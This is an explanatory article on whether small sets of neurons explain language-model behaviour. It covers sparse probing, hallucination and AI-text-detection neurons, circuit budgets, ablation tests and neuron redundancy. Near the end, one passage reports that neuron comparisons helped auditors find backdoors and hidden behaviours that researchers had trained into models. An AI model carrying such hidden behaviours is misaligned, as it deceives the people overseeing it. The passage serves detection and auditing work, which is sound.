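Researchers can choose one set of neurons for a whole task or a new set for every input, and a small *k* means something different in each case. Suppose a model answers questions about 30 countries and uses a different three neurons for each country. A researcher who chooses a new set for each question needs only three neurons at a time. A fixed set for the whole task would need 90, and a fixed set of three would cover only one country. Researchers who choose a new set for each input should therefore also report how many different neurons they used in total.

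A new set for each input has another drawback. If the score depends on the prediction that the researcher wants to explain, each set is fitted to its own prompt, and there is nothing to test on held-out prompts. Han and colleagues avoided this by fixing 0.1% of neurons per task. Shilov and colleagues scored neurons prompt by prompt but then looked for groups that recur, which they could test on new prompts. (A TopK SAE also chooses a new set on each input, but from its own learned features.)

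### A small example with a long tail

Suppose 42 units add to a score. Two of them contribute 2 each and the other forty contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 8. Any sensible ranking puts the two large units first. Together they contribute about ten times as much as a random control pair would on average, but only half of the total. Reaching 90% of the total, or 7.2, takes the top two and 32 of the small units.

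With the same ranking, whether the top two units are necessary or sufficient depends on the score required for the network to give its answer. If the score must exceed 3, the top two are sufficient, but removing them doesn't change the answer because the forty small units are also sufficient. If the score must exceed 5, the top two are necessary but not sufficient, so the network loses the answer whether they are removed or are the only units kept.

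Training a new probe on only the top two units can hide the half of the score that the other units supplied. If the small contributions rise and fall together with the large ones, the probe can double the weights on the top two and recover the full score. Its accuracy would then be perfect, but would not show how much of the original total the two units had supplied.

A ranking orders the units and, at best, gives the size of each one's effect. To find out how much of a behaviour the top *k* units account for, researchers have to test them together, preferably at several values of *k*.

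### Sparse probing

Early work on individual neurons mostly ranked them with a probe and then used the same probe to judge the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a good probe can get decent accuracy from poorly chosen neurons and a poor probe can do badly with well-chosen ones. One way to separate the two is to test the same ranking with several probes, and several rankings with the same probe.

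They also object that this kind of evaluation doesn't show whether the network uses the information. In a related study of BERT, *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, they compared neuron rankings both by probing and by changing the activations and observing the model's output. They concluded that individual neurons can control the output "to some extent".

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, tried to fix the first of these problems with *k*-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most *k* neurons. Finding the best *k* neurons out of thousands is hard because there are so many possible sets. For small *k*, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among neurons that had passed a first filter. For larger *k*, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained it on the rest and repeated. In every case,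 they trained a new probe on the neurons they kept.

They applied this method to more than 100 properties and seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties, such as being French text or Go code, had a neuron that seemed to respond to nothing else. Other properties took several neurons to detect. For the phrase "social security", they found three neurons in one layer that each responded to the phrase and also to many unrelated ones. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from other word pairs, as one would expect if the layer stores phrases in superposition.

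Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the French neuron mattered by setting it to zero. In the smallest model, the loss on French text (the error in predicting the next token) rose by 8% on average, and other languages were nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The large model has about 44 times as many neurons, so an effect 40 times smaller is not very surprising. But this result means that probing can single out a neuron as "the French neuron" even though the model processes French almost as well without it.

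The paper describes other limitations. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but more than half of its activity was on other text, mostly section titles, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score. A probe that needs three neurons is also ambiguous. The network may store one property across three overlapping neurons, or the property may combine three others that each have their own neuron, as in "living female soccer player". And because the method looks for the smallest adequate set, it can leave out neurons that duplicate the ones it has already chosen.

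### Neurons that predict hallucinations

The same approach became popular for behaviours that matter to safety. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate, meaning it gives a plausible but false answer. Changing these neurons' activations also affected how readily the models complied with what users wanted. The neurons were already predictive in the base models, before any training as assistants.

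Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They asked each model questions from three datasets, ten times each, and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. For each of the model's 348,160 neurons, they measured its share of what its layer adds to the residual stream. Then they trained a probe with an L1 penalty and kept every neuron with a nonzero weight.

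In Gemma, this left nine neurons for general trivia, eight for biomedical questions and four for questions from web searches. On new questions, the probes reached AUCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63, respectively, where 0.5 is guessing. The prediction result therefore extends to new questions, though only weakly for those from web searches.

The selection was much less stable than the prediction. The table gives the results for Gemma. For the trivia questions, Cavus and colleagues used a separate run that selected ten neurons.

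| Questions | Neurons selected | Closely correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled runs | Also in the top ranks with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

"Closely correlated" means an absolute correlation above 0.7, which held for 19 of the 22 neurons. The overlap between two runs is the number of neurons selected by both, divided by the number selected by at least one. For two sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six neurons. The runs differed only in which questions were resampled.

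The L1 penalty explains much of this. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe must put a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or they split it. Real neurons are only nearly identical, so chance details of the training data determine which one gets the weight. An L2 penalty uses squared weights, so splitting the weight evenly halves the penalty. It therefore spreads weight over the whole group of similar neurons, which changes the top k.

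No neuron appeared in all three sets, and the biomedical and web sets had none in common. Yet the probe trained on web questions reached an AUC of 0.81 on biomedical ones. Two sets of neurons with no overlap seem able to carry related information, which makes it unlikely that either is the unique set of hallucination neurons. One neuron in layer 16 appeared for two of Gemma's question sets and again in the medical model, and Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for future ablations.

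They also ran interventions and concluded that the neurons have a real but modest causal effect, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. In the medical model, switching off seven neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while switching off random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a larger change in the opposite direction. The significance test compared the ablated model with the normal one, not with the random controls.

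Switching these neurons off and doubling them both lowered accuracy in each model. If the neurons caused hallucinations, one would expect accuracy to rise when they were switched off. This looks more like mild general damage than control over hallucination, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the models' other abilities suffered. The result doesn't refute the original study's claim about compliance, because the team did not test compliance and used much smaller sets of neurons.

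### Enough for a probe

The selection can be stable. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. Their "neurons" are the 9,216 coordinates of BERT's residual stream at one position, 768 for each of its 12 layers, rather than hidden units of the MLP blocks. For each of the six models, they used 7,500 texts, half of them human, and ran the L1 selection 15 times on different splits of the data. Between 45 and 62 coordinates appeared in at least 12 of the 15 runs. The overlap between runs averaged 0.67 to 0.76, partly because they had chosen the penalty strength and the amount of data to make the selection stable.

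A probe restricted to these coordinates was 86.5 to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for a probe that used all 9,216. They then took the full probe, left its weights alone, and replaced the selected coordinates with their averages. (For this they used the 53 to 92 coordinates selected in each run.)

| Source of AI text | Accuracy of full probe | Drop without selected coordinates | Drop without random coordinates |
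|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| MPT | 97.2% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 1.06 | 0.06 |

For five of the six sources, removing the selected coordinates barely affected the full probe. This is another example of the long tail, since a few dozen coordinates are enough to read the answer, but so are the thousands that remain. Removal made a clear difference only for Cohere, where detection was already hardest.

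Blicharz and Grunwald also copied the selected coordinates from AI texts into human ones. This changed the full probe's classification from "human" to "AI" for 1 to 8% of texts, ten to sixteen times as often as copying random coordinates. Since at least 92% of classifications stayed the same, the coordinates aren't sufficient in the sense used here, although Blicharz and Grunwald describe the result as sufficiency. The restricted probe is better evidence that the coordinates are informative.

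A more basic limitation is that these experiments don't test a mechanism in BERT. The researchers changed the coordinates after BERT had produced them and passed them straight to the probe, without running any later layers on them. BERT wasn't trained to detect AI text, so the behaviour being tested is the probe's. Because the probe is a weighted sum, the effect on its output is the sum of each change times its weight. The experiments are therefore causal evidence only about which inputs the probe relies on.

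Randomly selected neurons can sometimes do nearly as well as carefully selected ones. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested the probes on pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". To see how few neurons were enough, they used an L1 penalty to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the residual-stream coordinates in six language models, and trained a new probe on each selection. For comparison, they trained probes on 30 random sets of the same size.

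Even the smallest selections, of roughly ten coordinates, worked well, but random selections also did to a considerable extent. The selected coordinates' advantage over random ones grew as the sets got smaller. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the information is widely distributed, with some coordinates carrying more of it than others, and suggest that grammaticality can potentially be localised to a handful of neurons.

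The random sets are evidence against that last suggestion. If most small sets of coordinates can be used to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, finding a set that works better doesn't locate anything in particular. This is expected in the residual stream, because a direction that encodes grammaticality will generally span many coordinates. Any claim that a property can be *read* from a small set therefore needs a comparison with random sets of the same size. Blicharz and Grunwald made this comparison for their interventions but not for their restricted probe.

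### How many parts to keep

In the methods so far, a penalty set the number of neurons. Researchers who rank parts of a model by ablation usually choose *k* themselves, often for convenience. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of *k* matters. Language models that write code tend to use Python when nobody specifies a programming language, and the researchers investigated whether a small group of attention heads and MLP blocks is responsible for a model's choice of language.

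They wrote 64 pairs of prompts that end with a tag naming the language of the next function. One prompt in each pair was in Python and the other in Rust, C# or PHP. Their score is the total probability of tokens typical of the other language minus that of tokens typical of Python, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the main experiment, with five base models and three languages, the scores of the two prompts in a pair differed by about 1.6 on average.

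To find a circuit, they ablated each head and MLP block on the non-Python prompt and kept the *k* whose ablation lowered the score most. They then patched these candidates into the Python prompt one at a time, ranked them by their effect, and added them in that order until their summed effects reached 90% of the full set's effect. They compared the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size.

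With *k* = 12, the circuit beat the random sets in one of the 15 combinations of model and language. With *k* = 40, it did so in six, including that one. A team that tried only *k* = 12 would have concluded that the preference has no compact location, as Kumar and colleagues did in an earlier version of the study.

A circuit can also beat random sets while explaining little of the behaviour. Of the six successful circuits, four moved the score by less than 0.07, a small fraction of the gap between the prompts, and the other two moved it by 0.61 and 1.25. The largest effect was for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where patching three MLP blocks and one attention head made the model prefer PHP after a Python prompt. The search with 12 candidates had found nothing in the same model, probably because the ablation ranking placed some of the parts that matter below twelfth.

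Sometimes the search found no compact set and returned every candidate. All five circuits that significantly moved the score in the wrong direction came from such cases. Kumar and colleagues traced the largest of these to activations from late layers, which are fitted to the middle of a C# function and disrupt the model when copied into a Python prompt. Someone relying only on the significance test might have mistaken this result for a circuit that suppresses C#.

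The choice of prompts had a larger effect than the choice of *k*. On functions taken from real programs, the same score differed between languages by about 0.01, and no circuit beat the random sets. The real programs mostly ended at points where the next word wasn't specific to one language, so there was little preference to measure. The models may still have a preference, but the 1.6 was measured at a position built to force a choice. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, much as researchers report results over several random seeds. That seems right, and the curve of results across budgets should include the size of the effect.

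### When even a perfect ranking fails

Most rankings are estimates, so better scores might fix these problems. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this in flyvis, a network small enough to measure every effect directly. Flyvis models the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Its wiring follows a map of the real brain, and researchers trained its remaining parameters to estimate how a scene is moving. It has 604 connections between cell types, and Dhawan removed each one separately in ten trained versions.

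These measurements can be used to check attribution estimates. When a connection's signal was replaced with an average, a gradient estimate designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects, while an estimate designed for setting connections to zero had a correlation of only 0.13. The mismatch mattered less for the 20 most important connections, which both estimates ranked well above most others. But even the better estimate placed only about 13 of them in its own top 20.

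Dhawan then kept the top *k* connections and set the others to zero. A set passed if the network still gave roughly the right direction and speed on at least six of eight clips of moving stripes, without runaway activity. Ranking connections by their *true* individual effects required keeping a median of 320 of the 604 to pass. One gradient method also needed 320, and another needed all 604. The reported sizes are 80, 160, 320 and 604, which suggests that Dhawan roughly doubled *k* at each step, so the real threshold may lie anywhere between 160 and 320, or about a quarter to a half of the connections.

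A search that ignored the ranking and added whichever connection helped most at each step did no better within its limit of 60 connections, so a bad ranking is not the only problem. The effect of removing one connection from an intact network is a poor guide to how well a group of connections works without the rest. Zeroing hundreds of connections also puts the network in a state very different from those it was trained in, so the test may overestimate how many connections the network needs.

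When Dhawan replaced the other connections with their averages instead of zero, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But in 13 of those 16, the remaining connections contained no path from the eye to the output, so the network's answer came from the replacements. Dhawan had averaged each connection's signal over time on the same clip, and those averages depend on which way the stripes move, so what looked like a tiny circuit was mostly leaked information. To measure single connections, Dhawan therefore used averages from clips of stripes moving in other directions.

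A poorly chosen measure can also produce small circuits. When Dhawan required only that a set keep at least 80% of the original output on one clip, the search found sets of two to eight connections. Some of the outputs were more than a thousand times too large, because removing most of the network had also removed whatever limited them. Each set passed on at most two of the eight clips.

Searching over whole cell types gave a smaller set, though for an easier target. Dhawan asked which cell types must stay active for the fly's motion detectors to keep their preferred directions. The search started from a core of 21 types, and adding a median of seven more was enough in 25 of the 50 trained networks. In six of those 25, Dhawan also pruned the connections and ended with 197 to 215 of the 604, so even a short list of cell types still involved about a third of the wiring. In the other 25 networks,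 which have the same wiring map and learned the same task, the search found no sufficient set within 15 additions.

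## How far small groups of neurons explain behaviour

Language models may be an easier case than the fly network, where the search for a short list of sufficient cell types failed half the time. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic published several studies defending individual neurons as units of analysis. Some of their evidence concerns whether a person can tell what a neuron does, and some concerns whether a few neurons are enough for a prediction. Showing that neurons are easy to interpret doesn't show that a few are enough, because a network could have interpretable neurons and still need a hundred thousand of them to predict each word.

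### The car among the dogs

A few famous examples did much to persuade researchers that neurons were the wrong units of analysis. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored "car" as a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This circuit was the original illustration of superposition.

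Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron uses the combination. If so, the mistake resembles one that people can make with probes, which is to assume that a network uses information because an observer can decode it. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata found more systematic evidence by retraining InceptionV1, the image model that much of the early work relied on. In the original model, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata added later improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also compared versions that differed 300-fold in size. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would lead one to expect more neurons that respond to mixtures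 of unrelated things.

In language models, Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron branches out into related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately.)

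Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Recursive generalisation makes counting even harder, because a generous reader can often come up with a link between two uses. The essay is best read as a working hypothesis, which is how Cammarata presents it.

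Much of this is compatible with superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model at or near full capacity compresses features in the residual stream rather than in its neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, the neurons could be readable even if the coordinates of the stream are not.

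### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues tested how well short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because if a neuron is active on texts about Colorado, a description that just mentions Colorado is enough to separate those texts from nearly all others.

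A harder test used the descriptions to simulate neurons' strong activations token by token. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron. This is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model, though it leaves out weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

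Tigges and colleagues then tested how much the weak activations matter. For each token, the experts chosen in a layer contain 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's average loss rose by only 2.9%.

An average over ordinary text can hide damage to reasoning. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, so keeping only the strongest activations evidently harms it. The term presumably means that both of the weighted sums a neuron in this model multiplies are negative. Before the multiplication, the first sum passes through a function called SiLU, which turns negative inputs into negative numbers no lower than about −0.28. The product is therefore positive but usually small, so a rule that keeps the strongest activations tends to discard it. Occasional errors also accumulate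 over a long argument. If a restriction introduced an error at 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step arguments would contain at least one.

The experiment also does not identify the neurons behind any particular behaviour. It keeps a different set of 320 neurons for each token and layer, so a neuron the model does not need for one word may be essential for the next. It also selects neurons for their large activations, regardless of their effect on the output. Someone studying why a model refuses a request would still have hundreds of neurons to examine in every layer, many of them probably related to grammar, punctuation or the topic.

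In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs many more of them. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which have no experts.

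| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The test is somewhat stricter for large models because they start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase. Needing more neurons also doesn't make any individual neuron harder to interpret. But explaining a prediction is still a serious problem, because nobody can follow 286,000 contributions to one word, however clear each one is.

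The reply also points out that the original test left untouched a "shared" expert that runs on every token. With that expert's neurons counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, although ranking all of them together would lower this to 12%. The reply adds that a router tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, so an expert's neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted their inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the inputs instead. inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

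### Finding groups that recur

Shilov and colleagues came closer to locating mechanisms by looking for groups of neurons, which they call communities, that matter together on many prompts. They didn't decide in advance what any community should do. Their ten million prompts for Llama-3.1-8B came from Wikipedia and from educational and mathematical web pages. They added about half a million more from sources such as code, quizzes and texts in other languages.

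Each prompt contributed 150 neurons, the five in each of 30 layers with the highest attribution to the model's top prediction at the last position. The selection excluded the last two layers, where attribution seemed less concentrated even on single prompts.

Shilov and colleagues next built a graph with neurons as its nodes. Two neurons that often matter will sometimes appear together by chance, so the strength of a link is a *z*-score, which measures how many standard deviations the number of joint appearances is above what the neurons' separate frequencies predict. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appeared together on 2,000, the *z*-score would be about 32. They linked pairs with a score of at least 8 and at least five joint appearances.

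To divide the graph into groups, they used the Leiden algorithm, which here searches for the division with the highest total of

*W* − *γN*,

where *W* is the combined strength of the links within a group, *N* is the number of pairs of neurons in it, and the total runs over all groups. A group adds to the total only if its average link, counting missing links as zero, is stronger than *γ*. Low values of *γ* give large, loose groups, and high values give small, tight ones. No single value suits every mechanism, so they ran the algorithm with six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons and discarded groups of more than 128.

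Finally, they applied the tests of necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity described earlier to new prompts. They tried various sets of a group's layers and counted a prompt as explained if the group passed all three tests on the same set.

Gradients were essential for building useful groups. In a smaller comparison, groups built from activation size alone covered 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than shuffled groups, while groups built from activation times gradient covered 9.9%. Activation size worked well enough for Tigges and colleagues to decide which activations to drop, but it is a poor guide to which neurons produce a prediction together.

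### What the groups cover

The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups. Shuffled groups may explain a layer when they include a neuron that matters by itself. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, for example, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A single group explained at least four layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

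A prompt counts as explained if a small group accounts for what the neurons in just one of the model's 32 layers contribute at the last position, while everything else in the network keeps running. The result therefore doesn't show that small groups explain a tenth of the model's behaviour. The twelve-layer figure is a better guide to how often a small group accounts for much of what the neurons contribute, though it still leaves out most of the layers.

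Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify by function the 5,281 groups that explained at least ten prompts at *γ* = 256. The last column gives each class's share of the prompts that these groups explain.

| Behaviour | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Layout and formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
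| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a partial word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Anything else | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |

The classifier may have mislabelled some groups, but the pattern is fairly clear. Most groups help select the next word in a routine way. One promotes "each" before "other", and another, of two neurons, makes the word "fraction" less likely. There are few grammar groups, but each applies to many sentences, as expected of a rule like the one for *an*. Another grammar group, of nine neurons, determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there".

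Other groups retrieve information or support computation. Seven neurons across four layers retrieve the filename "Delta.exe" from earlier in a prompt. A group of 42 neurons supports multiplication, and without it the model continues "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47. But groups found at this value of *γ* explain only 5.7% of all prompts, and retrieval and computation make up 2.9% of those, or fewer than two in every thousand prompts overall.

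The small number partly reflects the choice of texts and the method, so it doesn't show that computation rarely depends on small groups. Shilov and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the data used to build the graph, and frequent behaviours are easier to discover. The neurons in a compact mechanism may not appear together often enough to be linked if ordinary web pages seldom require that mechanism. Attribution can also miss neurons, and the clustering can separate neurons that work together because each run assigns every neuron to only one group. A search that examines only the last position can't find a mechanism that spans several positions.

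Failure to find a group therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is distributed, and 10.3% isn't an upper limit. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that networks may protect frequent computations that require exact answers, such as closing brackets, from interference by devoting separate neurons to them.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that activate it, but its output can be simpler than those texts suggest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have almost nothing else in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

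To read what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the logit lens, it allows for what the remaining layers do to a vector. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a small change to the stream at one position passes through the later layers and, through attention, shifts the final stream at that position and all later ones. The J-lens averages these effects over many examples to get one matrix for each layer,

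*J* = E[∂*h*(final)/∂*h*],

and reads an activation *h* at that layer as

softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*)),

where *U* is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling step before it. If *J* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this reduces to the logit lens, as *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes. To read a neuron, one puts its output vector in place of *h* and looks at which tokens rank highest. The vector's sign has to be reversed if the neuron's activation is negative, as it is for the "John" neuron.

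Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 that some positions produce very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations, then combines the matrices so that it mostly discards the bad clusters. Even a clean average gives only a neuron's typical effect, expressed in words, so it could misrepresent a neuron whose effect varies with context or doesn't correspond to any word.

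Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is consistent with the old observation that unrelated texts can activate the same neuron, since the neuron may add the same thing each time. It is also compatible with a neuron promoting one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because the two never occur together.

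Their second finding concerns whether neurons in different layers use the same directions. The residual stream has no built-in axes, so each layer could in principle write "John" in a direction of its own. One could not then compare neurons in different layers by their output vectors. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. For a group that spans several layers, this should make it easier to tell whether its members all push in one direction or carry out different steps. (A third finding, that facts depend on many neurons, concerns mechanisms that may not fit on a short list at all.)

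In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety. They chose neurons without labelled examples, based on what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

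Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, that researchers had trained into models. For this, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. This method is useful for finding what training changed, but less useful for studying a behaviour the original model already had, since the comparison would show no difference.

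### Unfamiliar text and harder behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a network's behaviour should predict what it does in new situations, so it matters a great deal which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The post proposes further tests on gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

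The post offers no evidence that neurons are harder to interpret on such texts. But the concern is reasonable, particularly for auditors, who look for behaviour that ordinary text rarely brings out. Shilov and colleagues' results also depended on their data, and the protein circuit looked accurate until researchers tested it at other positions.

testingthewaters also suggests asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. Many of the discovered groups would struggle with this test, because anyone who reads "farmers often come together to help" can guess that "each other" may follow. That doesn't make the groups unreal, since the causal tests show that the model depends on them. It does mean that success with common phrases is weak evidence about behaviours that people can't already predict.

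Han and colleagues provide some evidence about harder tasks, using models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on another. The table shows the average drop in accuracy by domain, in percentage points.

| Kind of task | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
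| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Small groups of neurons therefore matter for reasoning as well as for grammar and stock phrases. But the effect is much weaker for social reasoning than for language, and the sets for two tasks of the same kind shared only 12.9% of their neurons on average. Han and colleagues also didn't test the selected neurons alone by ablating the other 99.9%, so their results can't show that those neurons are enough for any of these tasks. Even 0.1% can be many neurons, since it is a thousand in a model with a million.

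## When several sets of parts can do the same work

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two units' activations, and both activations are 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, and removing both brings it to 0. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time will see no effect and may conclude that the mechanism is somewhere else. Gradients don't help much, because if the second unit is at 0.99 instead of 1, gradient attribution assigns the entire output to the first unit and nothing to the second, although removing the first would lower the output by only 0.01.

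If the output is instead the *smaller* of the two activations, removing either unit destroys it, so each seems to do all the work. To tell such cases apart, one can calculate the interaction

*I* = *E*(A and B) − *E*(A) − *E*(B),

where each *E* is the drop in output after removing the units in brackets. The interaction is 1 when the output is the larger activation, −1 when it is the smaller, and 0 when the two activations simply add up. A positive value is a sign of redundancy. Nobody can calculate it from single ablations, because these supply only the last two terms.

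### The six *an* neurons, subset by subset

The six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B follow *an* with a vowel sound resemble the case of the larger activation. Shilov and colleagues showed that the neurons are together necessary and, within their layers, sufficient, but their tests did not show what each neuron contributes.

To find out, they took 100 prompts on which the group passes both tests and tried all 64 subsets of its six neurons. The other MLP neurons in the six layers stayed off, except for the four always-active ones. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so the table names them by layer.

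| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The group works about equally well without any one of its members, even the layer 14 neuron, which can do most of the group's work when it is the only one left. Removing the most damaging pair gives 0.65, just short of the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues require to count a prediction as disrupted. The group's importance becomes clear only when three members are removed at once.

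The neurons in layers 5 and 14 are enough by themselves, and those in layers 5 and 12 are roughly at the sufficiency limit of 0.2. Both pairs include the layer 5 neuron, but the other five neurons are enough without it, so it would be a mistake to call either pair *the* location of the rule.

This redundancy seems to be limited to the group. Removing all six changed the prediction drastically even though the rest of the network was still running, so no other part took over. It also changed the prediction more than ablating nearly every MLP neuron in the six layers, with a median divergence of 4.99 against 3.15. A plausible reason is that some of the other neurons counteract the six, and nothing offsets their effect once the six are removed.

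Other groups are less redundant. The group that copies names from earlier in the prompt depends so heavily on one neuron that testing neurons one at a time would find it immediately. A group's size and overall necessity do not show whether it is redundant or depends heavily on one neuron.

### Parts that respond to a loss

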